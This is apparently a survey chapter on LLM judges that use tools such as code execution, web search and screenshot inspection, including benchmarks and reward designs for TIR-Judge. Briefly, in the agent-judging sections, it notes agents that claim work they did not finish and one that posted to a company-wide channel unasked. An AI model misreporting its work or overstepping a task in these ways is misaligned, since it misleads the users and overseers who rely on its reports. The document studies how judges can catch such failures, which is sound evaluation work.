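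Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that they are right. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) compared GPT-5-Mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges of whether responses met their constraints. The three gave similar compliance rates, and the paper concludes that judging compliance is an objective task on which leading models agree. But judges often share errors, as Kohli's panel of nine did, and these three would also give similar rates if they all overlooked the same violations. GPT-4o accepted about 346 of the 429 violations on VIFBENCH when it had to answer without reasoning, nearly the same number as GPT-4.1.

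The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these judges and may well count better when they can reason at length. Benchmark designers still prefer code where it works. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) recommends checking format constraints with programs, because they give the same verdict every time, and everything else with a judge. It also advises readers to trust the ranking of models more than the judge's absolute scores, which is sensible as long as the judge makes similar errors on every model.

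*UNSPECIFIC* (August 2026) divides the work differently, putting rules for word counts in its judge's prompt. Under these rules, a response meets a request for "about N words" only if its length is within 10% of N. GPT-4.1's second count of the project-management text was 22% too high, and an error of that size would make a judge fail a response of exactly the right length.

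## Adding tools to an existing judge for arithmetic, code, facts and agents' work

NSVIF prompts an ordinary language model to write and run checkers. Developers have tried the same approach on other mistakes that are hard to catch by reading, such as programs that give wrong output, arithmetic errors, false claims, and computer tasks that only look finished.

### How prompts give a judge tools

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a system that adds three tools to an ordinary pairwise judge. It works in four steps:

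1. A language model answers fixed questions about each response, such as whether it contains facts that a web search could check, whether running code might help, and whether it involves arithmetic. The answers determine which tools run.
2. Each chosen tool examines each response separately and reports what it found.
3. The model sees the user's request, both responses and all the reports, and picks the better response.
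4. If no tool seems useful, the system skips steps 2 and 3 and takes the ordinary judge's verdict. If tools seem useful for only one of the two responses, it chooses between the two routes at random.

The fact-checker searches the web. The code tool sends each response to OpenAI's code interpreter, a service in which a model writes and runs programs. The model is instructed to write and run unit tests, each of which runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. The maths tool uses the same service, but with instructions to write code that validates the answer. Findeis and colleagues added the maths tool because the general code tool did poorly on mathematics in early trials.

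They compared the system with several ordinary judges. With the simplest prompt, the judge only picks the better text. With a longer one, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, it also writes its own answer first. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the gold label.

| Test | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, 100 pairs | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
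| | GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems, 310 pairs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| | GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH, 483 pairs | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| | GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

For the factual pairs, GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of them. Adding tools appears to help one GPT-4o judge by 18 points and the other by only 2 because the two judges start from different scores. With tools, both rows describe nearly the same system, since it fell back on the ordinary judge for only 2.2% of these pairs, and Findeis and colleagues reused the same runs of the first three steps with each fallback judge. The longer prompt alone closed 15 of the 18 points, at a small fraction of the cost of searching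 for every claim.

Three non-expert human annotators agreed with the gold labels in 77% of the comparisons where they named a winner, and they called 18% of the comparisons ties. The tool-assisted judge was slightly better than the annotators at checking dates and names.

### Running programs

Each programming pair contained a known correct solution to a competition problem and a GPT-4 solution that failed the problem's tests. The ordinary judges chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. A judge that couldn't follow the code and simply guessed would have scored about 50%, so something about the wrong programs must have led these judges to prefer them. Findeis and colleagues suggest self-preference, since GPT models were judging GPT-4's code against existing solutions in a different style. Running the code removed most of this effect, because a program's output doesn't depend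 on its style.

Even so, the tool-assisted judges were wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. The judge doesn't have the official tests, so it must invent inputs and work out the right outputs itself, which on a hard problem can be nearly as difficult as solving it. A wrong program passes if the inputs miss the case that breaks it, and a correct program fails if the judge gets an expected output wrong. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* reports that writing unit tests and predicting correctness directly both become unreliable on harder problems, though combining the two worked better than either alone. Models also wrote more accurate and more varied tests when they wrote them one after another than when they wrote each independently.

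Adding tools lowered agreement by up to 9 points on the simple coding tasks in RewardBench, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%. At 97%, a judge without tools gets about five of the 164 pairs in each programming language wrong. Tools can therefore correct only about five verdicts, while every badly written test can overturn one of the 159 or so that were right. Findeis and colleagues think noise from the code interpreter may explain the drop.

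These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones read code much better. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware language. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. For a judge like that, running the code would be most useful for correcting wrong rejections. The programming pairs above can't measure how often a judge rejects correct code, because a pairwise judge has to accept one of the two programs.

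### Why calculating did not fix the hard arithmetic

Findeis and colleagues also collected 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and paired its wrong answers with the correct ones. With tools, agreement stayed near 56%, and the Arena-Hard judge did better without them. With so few pairs, 56% is not clearly different from guessing. Two of the gold labels were also wrong, and the tool-assisted judge lost points on those pairs for preferring the correct answer.

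One of the problems suggests why a calculator is little help. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. Each year it grows seven lemons, which he sells for $1.50 each, and costs $3 to look after. How many years will it take before he starts earning money? One response divides $90 by the yearly profit of $7.50 and answers 12. The other does the same calculation, then adds a year because Carlos has only broken even after 12 years, and answers 13, which is the gold label. Every calculation in both responses is correct, so checking them in Python will confirm both. The responses differ on what "starts earning" means, and a program that checks the answer has to be written for one reading or the other.

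The choice of problems made this worse, because GPT-4o had already misread or mishandled all of them once, and a check written by the same model is likely to repeat the mistake. RewardMATH pairs a correct solution with one chosen at random from nine wrong ones, and its problems were not picked for GPT-4o's failures on them. On RewardMATH, the tools raised agreement to almost 93%, although this figure comes from a single run.

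### Choosing the right tool, or none

Most chatbot requests need neither a search nor a program. The tools were not designed for RewardBench's chat and safety sections, where the system fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of pairs. It still used a tool for the rest, and overall agreement fell by up to 2 points.

Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of these pairs on which the system had used a tool and still chosen the wrong response. In 18 of them the ordinary judge was wrong too, so the tool hadn't made the result worse. In nine, the system had picked an unsuitable tool. Six pairs belong to both groups, and the nine pairs in neither group had various causes. Typically, the system picked an unsuitable tool when the request was dangerous. It fact-checked both responses and preferred the more accurate one, when it should have preferred the one that refused.

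The ordinary judge was presumably right on the 12 pairs outside the group of 18, so using tools made those verdicts worse. This sample can't explain the system's errors on programs or long factual answers, since it contains neither, but it supports the researchers' advice to activate a tool only for a narrow range of tasks where it is likely to help.

Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search and let it decide how to use them, without the questions, the separate reports or the final comparison. It did not improve notably on any of four tests, and with the Arena-Hard prompt it often failed to give its verdict in the required form. Models have since become much better at using tools, so this result may not hold for current ones.

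You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe other ways to make the choice. Some judges follow fixed rules based on the type of task, while others search only if the evidence they have seems weak. More flexible systems use the result of one check to decide on the next, or devise new tests as they go. In a sample of 34 tool-assisted judges, You and colleagues counted how many could use each kind of tool:

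| Tool | Judges |
|---|---|
| Running code | 17 |
| Web search | 13 |
| Searching a fixed collection of documents or data | 8 |
| A separate model for reading images | 7 |
| Solvers, theorem provers and calculators | 5 |
| Cropping or comparing images | 3 |
| Command line | 3 |
| Operating a graphical interface | 2 |
| Machine translation | 2 |

### How search-based fact-checking works

The fact-checker in Findeis and colleagues' system follows the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. An earlier method, FActScore, splits long texts into single facts and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE uses Google Search instead, and it also makes each fact understandable on its own and checks whether it is relevant.

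One of the factual pairs, on the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa, illustrates the steps. One response gives the tower nine storeys, and the other gives the correct number, eight.

- Split: a language model breaks each response into single facts, such as "The final design included nine storeys."
- Make self-contained: the model rewrites this as "The final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa included nine storeys." Otherwise, the search would not know which design to look for.
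- Search: the model decides what to look up and retrieves results, with up to three searches per fact in Findeis and colleagues' version.
- Decide: the model reads the results and writes a short justification and a verdict on the fact.

SAFE labels each fact as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Findeis and colleagues left out the relevance check because they count any false statement as a fault when comparing two responses. Their tool then turns the verdicts into a list of ticks and crosses for the final comparison.

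Only the search brings in evidence from outside the model. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their tool relies on the model to judge the search results and doesn't verify them in any other way. If the results include an outdated page or a copied error, the tool catches it only if the model detects it. The tool must also label each fact truthful or not, so a true but obscure detail that the search didn't find can get the same label as a falsehood. SAFE's "unsupported" label can also cover both.

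The model also has to work out what the separate verdicts mean for the response as a whole. Three errors in minor dates may matter less than one in the main claim. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a modified version of SAFE for questions about medical cases, legal cases and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. It splits an answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet into facts, discards those a Google search could not verify, checks the rest, and has Claude 3.5 Sonnet combine the results into a verdict. A diagnosis can be wrong even if every fact in it is true, and the same model that wrote the answer has to find that kind of mistake.

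Checking every fact is also slow and expensive. If two responses contain 20 facts each, Findeis and colleagues' method needs 40 calls to rewrite the facts, 40 to decide on them, and five to choose the tools, split the responses and compare them. That makes 85 calls, compared with one for an ordinary judge, plus up to 120 searches and any calls needed to write the search queries. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes that long responses often contain hundreds of facts. It proposes a cheaper first check, after which only the facts that remain unsupported are searched on Google.

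### Searching only when the judge is unsure

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, save searches by relying on the judge's own uncertainty. The judge first decides from memory whether a short answer is correct. The program reads the probabilities behind that verdict and calculates their entropy:

U = −Σ p × log p

U is close to zero if the judge gives "true" a probability of 99%, and highest if it gives "true" and "false" 50% each. When U is below a threshold, the program accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it searches the web for the original question, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. If U is still above a second threshold, the program gives no verdict and leaves the answer for a person to judge.

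The thresholds come from a sample with gold labels. For each pair of thresholds, the program counts the verdicts that the system would accept and how many of them are wrong. It then calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible given those counts, and picks the thresholds that accept the most verdicts while keeping this rate under a chosen limit. With 95% confidence and no errors among m accepted verdicts, the highest plausible rate is

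1 − 0.05^(1/m)

So promising an error rate of at most 5% requires at least 59 accepted verdicts with no mistakes. The promise strictly holds only for thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many threshold pairs and keeping the best weakens it, and Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

Searching greatly increased the share of answers that small judges could evaluate with an error rate of at most 20%. Qwen3-8B generated the answers in this table.

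| Questions | Judge | Accepted from memory alone | Accepted with search when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 100% |

A 20% error rate is high, though. With a 5% limit on errors, no judge could accept more than about a fifth of the answers on any of the four question sets. Judging a stronger model was also harder. On Natural Questions, the Qwen3-8B judge accepted 47% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, compared with 82% of the weaker model's.

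In 14% to 29% of cases, the judge was less certain after reading the search results. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches three months later, the share of pages common to both sets of results was 47% for TriviaQA and 40% for HotpotQA. Error rates still stayed under the chosen limits, probably because many pages contain the answer to a well-known trivia question. The same may not be true of recent events or specialist topics.

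One search for the question may not settle an ambiguous answer. *SAGE* (2025), earlier work by the same researchers, has the judge search for evidence about the specific answer, summarize what it finds, consider what is missing and search again. This takes more computation than a single search but is more reliable in ambiguous cases.

### Judging agents by inspecting their work

An agent can end its work with a confident report that it has updated the database and saved the slides. The evidence of whether it did so is in the database and the slides, not in the report.

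*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges do by reading alone. Six judges scored planned sequences of tool calls, such as retrieving a contract before notifying its owner, without executing them. On the hardest requests, with no reference, the judges' agreement with a rule-based program's scores ranged from 77% to 82%. The judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to leading commercial models, so using a bigger judge improved agreement only slightly.

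Part of this ceiling may come from the test. Verma and colleagues made requests harder by wording them more vaguely but kept the same expected sequence, so a judge can lose points for accepting another sensible plan. When they had people check 120 hard cases, the people agreed with the program on 92.7% of scores, which limits how much of the ceiling this can explain.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, let judges inspect the results of agents' work directly. They collected 516 records of agents searching the web, changing files and databases, and editing office documents. For the file, database and document tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the computer to the state the agent left it in, so that a judge could open the spreadsheet or query the database. Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3.

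The gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-5-mini improved by 31 points on slide presentations but by less than 2 on databases, where its F1 reached 67.3. A judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 66.7 on a balanced set, so GPT-5-mini's database verdicts were of little use even with tools. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that their tool-assisted judges consistently beat the best judges without tools is true of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not of GPT-5-mini. Even with tools, GPT-5-mini scored below Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 75.1 without them.

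Allowing more rounds of interaction raised scores on all the tasks tested, but more reasoning or more evidence didn't always help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. On word-processing tasks, judges did best with screenshots alone, and adding a text description of the interface lowered their scores.

### When looking selectively is worse than seeing everything

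In *AJ-Bench*, the tools gave judges evidence that was missing from the agent's record. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of tools when the record contains all the evidence but there is too much of it. A typical item is a recording of about 120 steps on a computer, each with a screenshot and a description of the action, and the judge must decide whether the recording fulfils an instruction.

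People made all the recordings. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions, such as one for a logo with a triangle and one for a logo with a different shape, and carried out both. Matching each recording with the other instruction produced failures that look like competent, finished work. The full set has 523 successes and 850 failures. Lù and colleagues put 528 of these into a hard subset because three open models had often judged them wrongly.

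A direct judge received every screenshot in one prompt. A tool-assisted judge chose which screenshots to view. It worked inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools for opening files and manages what it has read so far. The table shows balanced accuracy on the hard subset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. The last column is an average over the full set.

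| Judge | Direct | With tools | Screenshots opened with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

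Only GPT-5.5 gained much from tools. It accepted more of the successes (72% instead of 56%) and rejected more of the failures (90% instead of 81%). Some of this gain may come from sharper images, because the direct judges received screenshots shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels.

Qwen 3.6 27B did better when it saw everything than when it used tools. With tools, it rejected slightly more of the failures (65% instead of 62%) but accepted far fewer of the successes (75% instead of 94%). It was also better without tools (96.0% compared with 93.6%) on the easier items, which the three models that defined the hard subset mostly judged correctly. The choice of hard items therefore probably doesn't explain the result alone, although those three models were themselves tool-assisted judges and one was a larger Qwen.

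A likely reason is that Qwen opened only six of about 120 screenshots, so it could easily miss the moment when someone drew the wrong shape. Gemma 4 31B opened one, the minimum the prompt requested, and did no better than guessing. The final screenshot alone isn't enough either, since a judge that saw it and the instruction, but not the list of actions, scored 49.1% in a separate test. Claude Opus 4.7, however, reached 76.0% after opening fewer than eight screenshots on average, presumably because it chose them well.

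The harness also affects a judge's score. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 77.2% in OpenCode. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and only 51.2% in OpenHands. A developer who tried only OpenHands might wrongly conclude that Qwen can't judge such recordings.

All the judges had trouble with side effects, where the agent achieves the goal but also does something unwanted. In one recording, the agent posted a project update to a company-wide channel, which the user hadn't asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 24% of such failures, Claude Opus 4.7 12% and Qwen 3.6 27B 6%. These figures understate how often the judges rejected such recordings, because a judge also had to name the type of failure. Still, it is much easier to confirm that a requested file exists than to confirm that nothing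 else went wrong, and a judge that doesn't look for side effects won't open the screenshots that show them.

### What the checks cost

For each recording, GPT-5.5 in Codex made about 19 tool calls, read more than 500,000 tokens and cost $0.40. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.66 per recording. Judging all 1,373 items once with GPT-5.5 would cost about $550. Human reviewers would cost more, since they needed 1.7 hours per recording for the first round of review alone. But reinforcement learning can require many thousands of verdicts, and 100,000 would cost $40,000 at $0.40 each.

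Time can be as much of a problem as money. You et al. point out that delays add up when each check depends on the result of the one before. A judge can look up 20 separate facts at once, but it has to read one screenshot before deciding which to open next. These delays make judges with tools awkward to use for moderating live conversations or providing rewards during training.

Adding tools doesn't guarantee a better verdict. A survey by You and colleagues compared published and reproduced scores on RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, another set of paired responses, and found no consistent advantage for judges that carry out separate checks. VerifiAgent, which uses prompts to choose between running code, searching and using a solver, scored 80.0% on the mathematics in RM-Bench but only 41.3% on chat, where guessing gives 50%. The low chat score may not be due to the tools, because the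 survey doesn't report how the same model, Qwen3-8B, would have scored without VerifiAgent. TIR-Judge, which was trained to use tools, was the only judge with separate checks that clearly beat reasoning models without tools on RM-Bench as a whole.

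## Training a judge to write and run its own checks

Judges guided only by prompts often pick an unsuitable tool, write a faulty test or look at too little of the evidence. Developers can instead train a model on judging tasks to use its tools better. They need many responses with gold labels and must decide whether to reward only the verdict or also how the judge reached it.

### Imitating GPT-4's tool use

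Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trained an early judge of this kind, called Themis. Themis is a reward model, so its final output is a numerical score. Before producing the score, it selects a tool, calls it and writes out what follows from the result. Its seven tools include a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and Google Search.

To create the training data, GPT-4 wrote a plausible wrong answer to go with each good one, chose the tool calls and wrote the reasoning, while people carried out the calls. Li and colleagues then trained Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to reproduce the reasoning and tool calls and to score the good answer higher. Its accuracy on new pairs was 93.3%, compared with 75.6% for the same model trained as an ordinary reward model.

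Themis was more accurate than an ordinary reward model on translation (90.9% against 33.7%) but less accurate on questions that needed Google Search (64.9% against 72.4%). Li and colleagues attribute the lower search accuracy to the mixed sources of the questions, many of which came from Reddit. The ordinary model's 33.7% is well below chance, which suggests that something about GPT-4's wrong translations led it to score them higher than the correct ones.

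The test pairs also came from the same process as the training pairs. On 150 pairs from a different dataset of human preferences, Themis scored 55.0%, barely better than guessing, though the ordinary reward model scored 35.8%.

To test whether the tool results affected the scores, Li and colleagues changed weather reports, for example from sunny to raining, so that a right answer became wrong. Themis mostly followed the altered report.

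### A fixed set of checks

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system that needs no new training. It adds the results of two checks to the score of an existing reward model, ArmoRM:

total = ArmoRM's score + factual check + constraint check

A language model first reads the user's instruction and decides which checks to run. For the constraint check, it writes a Python checker for each hard constraint, repairs any that crash, and averages the results, so a response that meets two of three constraints gets 0.67. The factual check covers only the claims on which the two responses differ, which reduces the number of searches.

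To test the constraint check, Peng and colleagues built IFBench, which has 444 pairs of GPT-4o responses. One response in each pair meets every constraint in its instruction and the other breaks at least one. On the 264 pairs where the worse response breaks only one constraint, ArmoRM alone picked the right response 59.5% of the time, and the full system, running on GPT-4o mini, did so 78.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the constraint checkers with a direct score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on all of IFBench fell from 75.5% to 60.4%.

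On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, the factual check was less accurate when GPT-4o mini used Google (60.7%) than when it relied on its memory (68.2%), possibly because the search results contained irrelevant text. With Llama 3 8B, searching raised accuracy slightly, from 52.9% to 55.2%.

The Llama version, a small model, had more trouble choosing the check. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 52.9% to 73.1% when the researchers always selected the factual check for it.

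Peng and colleagues also trained a 7B model on pairs of its own responses that the Llama version had ranked. The model scored 58.2% on IFEval, a test of constraints that code can check, compared with 52.7% when ArmoRM ranked the pairs.

### How TIR-Judge works

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to teach a judge both when to run code and what code to write. They call it TIR-Judge, after "tool-integrated reasoning", and built it on two small Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its only tool is Python. A judgment goes as follows:

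1. The judge reads the instruction and the response or responses, and reasons about what it needs to check.
2. If a check needs an exact result, the judge writes a short program.
3. A sandbox, which is a closed environment that protects the rest of the computer, runs the program and adds the output to the judge's text. If the program crashes, the judge sees only the last line of the error message.
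4. The judge continues reasoning from the output and can write another program. Training allows three runs per judgment.
5. The judge gives a score or names the best response.

In one example, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees. A text-only judge puts the poem's length at 392 words and passes it. TIR-Judge reads the poem to check its form and topic, then counts the words with one line of Python, gets 321 and fails it.

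The training set has 26,361 items: 8,036 on mathematics, 6,472 on coding, 4,000 on general helpfulness, 3,590 on other reasoning, 3,263 on following instructions that code can check, and 1,000 on safety. Apart from 1,461 listwise items, the set is split equally between pointwise and pairwise judging. People supplied some of the gold labels. For the rest, small open models wrote responses to tasks with known answers or checkable constraints, and a program determined which were right.

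### What the reward encourages

Each training judgment earns

R = correctness × (0.1 + 0.9 if the format and the tool use are both clean)

Correctness is 1 if the verdict matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. The format is clean if the verdict and any code appear between the required markers. Tool use is clean if every program runs without an error and the judge stays within three runs.

| Verdict | Format and code | Reward |
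|---|---|---|
| Right | Clean | 1 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 1 |
| Right | A program crashed | 1 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.1 |
| Wrong | Clean | 0 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0 |
| Wrong | A program crashed | 0 × (0.1 + 0) = 0 |

A right verdict with broken code therefore earns a tenth of the full reward, but the effect on training depends on the judge's other attempts at the same item. The judge makes eight attempts, and the training algorithm turns each reward into an advantage:

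advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose three attempts are right with clean code, one is right but has broken code and so earns only 0.1, and four are wrong. The average reward is 0.39, and the advantages are about +1.3, −0.6 and −0.8, so training discourages the attempt with broken code almost as much as the wrong ones. If that attempt had been the only right one of the eight, its advantage would have been about +2.6, the same as for a lone right verdict with clean code. The 0.1 reward therefore matters most on items the judge rarely gets right, and once the judge does better, it works as a penalty for broken code.

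The formula gives no bonus for using a tool and takes points away when code fails, so writing a program is worthwhile only if it improves the judge's accuracy enough to outweigh the risk of a crash. Suppose reading alone gives the right verdict 60% of the time, and running code raises this to 85%, but 5% of judgments include a crash. The expected reward rises from 0.60 to 0.85 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1), or about 0.81. On an easy item, where code raises accuracy only from 95% to 96%, the expected reward falls from 0.95 to about 0.92, so the judge earns more by reading alone.

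In a later version of the paper, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tried adding the three parts of the reward instead of multiplying them. With a sum, a judge can get some reward for tidy code even when its verdict is wrong. The 4B judges' average pairwise accuracy on five tests fell by about five points.

For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, Xu and colleagues added a stricter rule, under which the judge gets full reward only if it runs no code. A right verdict earns just 0.1 if the judge ran code. This should prevent the needless fact-checking that misled Findeis and colleagues' system on dangerous requests. But it means TIR-Judge doesn't learn from experience that code is unhelpful on these prompts. Everyday chat requests also sometimes include a word limit, and the rule would then penalize the judge for using code to count the words.

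### With and without a teacher

Small models write poor code at first, so Xu and colleagues tried two ways to get training started. For TIR-Judge-Distill, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged items using code, and the researchers kept about 10,000 of its records that ended in the right verdict. The small model learned to imitate these before RL began.

TIR-Judge-Zero is trained without a teacher, starting with RL on the Qwen model. The resulting judge then makes four attempts at each item. A program keeps only attempts with a correct verdict, a valid format and no errors, then picks the one with the fewest tool calls. The researchers train the original Qwen model to imitate the selected attempts, apply RL again, and repeat the cycle. Imitating selected attempts without RL brought only modest gains.

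"Without a teacher" means no stronger model demonstrates how to judge. The method still needs gold labels for all 26,361 items, so it doesn't show that a judge can improve without an outside source of correct answers.

The version trained without a teacher did slightly better overall. Among the 8B judges, it averaged 75.7% on the five tests, compared with 73.0% for the version trained with a teacher, though that version was better at checking constraints. Training without a teacher took 29 hours on eight graphics processors and cost about $690, while training with one took 11 hours and cost about $340.

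### Counting the letter O

One test item asks for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals, in which the letter O appears at least 40 times. The untrained Qwen3-8B, judging by reading, counted line by line and found 23 Os in Response A and 20 in Response B. It judged that both fell short but chose B, writing that B was more detailed and "contains more" Os, with 20 compared with 23.

Its reasoning about the Os contains three kinds of error. Some individual counts are wrong: it found one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and one in "IT HAS BEEN SOME TIME SINCE YOU MOVED AWAY", which has three. The total for A is also wrong, because the thirteen partial counts sum to 26. Finally, it treats 20 as more than 23.

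TIR-Judge-Zero wrote a program with two kinds of test:

```
response_a.count('O')
response_a == response_a.upper()
```

The first line counts capital Os. The second converts the response to capitals and checks whether that changed anything. Both responses had plenty of capital Os (58 in A and 60 in B), but B failed the second test because it contains the word "remember" in lowercase. TIR-Judge chose A. Xu and colleagues print shortened versions of the responses, so readers can't recount the Os, but they can see the lowercase "remember".

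Reading would have been enough to notice "remember". Qwen did check the capitals in B, but it wrongly reported that the whole response was in capitals.

### Separating the tools from the training

TIR-Judge differs from an ordinary Qwen judge in both its tools and its training, so the fairest comparison is with text-only judges that were also trained with RL. Their developers reward correct verdicts and let the judge work out its own way of reasoning. *J1* (Whitehouse et al., 2026) reports that its judge learned to set its own criteria, write a reference answer and correct its first assessment. *JURIST* (2026) applies the same approach to comparing programs, without running them.

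The table shows pairwise accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The mathematics and constraint items are from PPE Correctness, the set of five tests. RRM and RM-R1 are text-only judges trained with RL.

| Judge | Mathematics | Constraints (IFEval) | IFBench | Coding (CodeJudgeBench) | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 80.2% | 58.4% | 61.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, tools but no training | 85.2% | 60.8% | 52.5% | 54.9% | 65.9% |
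| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 90.4% | 85.7% | 74.3% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 94.0% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| RRM 7B, text only | 88.0% | 53.6% | 60.1% | 63.4% | 67.0% |
| RRM 32B, text only | 94.3% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| RM-R1 32B, text only | 95.4% | 63.3% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 85.5% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tools but no training | 87.5% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 66.3% | 74.6% |

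When given tools without training, Qwen3-8B improved by five points on mathematics and two on constraints, but got worse on the other tests. In pointwise judging, its accuracy on IFBench fell from 55.9% to 27.1%, while the trained 8B judges reached 66.8% and 68.4%.

The fall to 27.1% looks more like a breakdown than bad judgment. In this format, the judge scores each response separately and gets half credit for a tie, so giving every response a 5 would earn 50%. To get 27.1%, the judge must have failed on at least 46% of the pairs, either by scoring the worse response higher or by returning no usable score. Xu and colleagues found format errors in under 1% of cases and syntax errors in about 5%, too few to explain the drop. They attribute smaller drops in Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to the model running out of tool calls before finishing, and the same may have happened to Qwen.

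Judges trained without tools also do poorly on the constraint items. The five text-only RL judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 53.0% and 63.9%. RRM 32B matched TIR-Judge-Zero on mathematics, with 94.3%, but got only 60.2% on constraints. Long reasoning apparently makes up for the lack of tools better on competition problems than on constraints such as word counts.

However, these judges started from different models and learned from different data. TIR-Judge trained on thousands of instructions with code-checkable constraints, the same kind as in the test, which could explain part of its lead. To rule this out, Xu and colleagues repeated the RL on identical data with code execution disabled. The judge with tools did better on reasoning and constraints, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison is the best evidence that the tools matter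 in addition to the training. But it covers only one round of RL, and the paper charts the results without giving the scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

A judge can also benefit from tools without being trained to use them. Xu and colleagues also ran Peng and colleagues' fixed set of checks on Qwen3-8B, and it scored 73.0% on the constraint items and 67.0% on IFBench. Its gain on the constraint items was more than half the 27 points that the best trained 8B judge gained, though the system also had ArmoRM's help. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nine points on these items once it could run code. RL probably helps most when the model is small and has to organize the checks itself.

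### Where text-only judges did better

Xu and colleagues emphasize that an 8B judge with tools beats 32B text-only judges on PPE Correctness. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B averages 75.7%, RM-R1 32B 75.6% and RRM 32B 75.3%. These averages cover five kinds of item, and TIR-Judge-Zero leads only because of the constraint items. Without them, it averages 74.5%, RM-R1 32B 78.8% and RRM 32B 79.0%. TIR-Judge-Distill 8B would drop to 69.9%, about level with the 7B version of RM-R1. Tools have made a small judge excellent at the constraint items, where text-only judges barely beat guessing, but the larger text-only judges are still level or ahead on the other four kinds.

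The most surprising result is in coding, where RRM 32B beat TIR-Judge by more than six points on CodeJudgeBench even though TIR-Judge can run the programs it compares. A judge that runs code still has to write good test cases, and a larger model may gain more from analyzing the program than a smaller one gains from running it.

Of the trained judges that use tools, the 4B TIR-Judge-Zero scored highest on JudgeBench, at 73.7%, but this was below both 32B judges. Newer models score much higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% in Norman and colleagues' tests, with no tools and little built-in reasoning.

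TIR-Judge can run Python but has no search tool, so it can't look up facts. On the factuality section of RewardBench 2, its 8B versions scored 64% to 65%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4, a far larger text-only judge. Opus also scored higher on safety, with 89.5% compared with 82% to 83%. TIR-Judge-Zero scored higher than Opus on mathematics, with 84.1% compared with 74.9%, but lower overall, with 73.4% compared with 76.5%.

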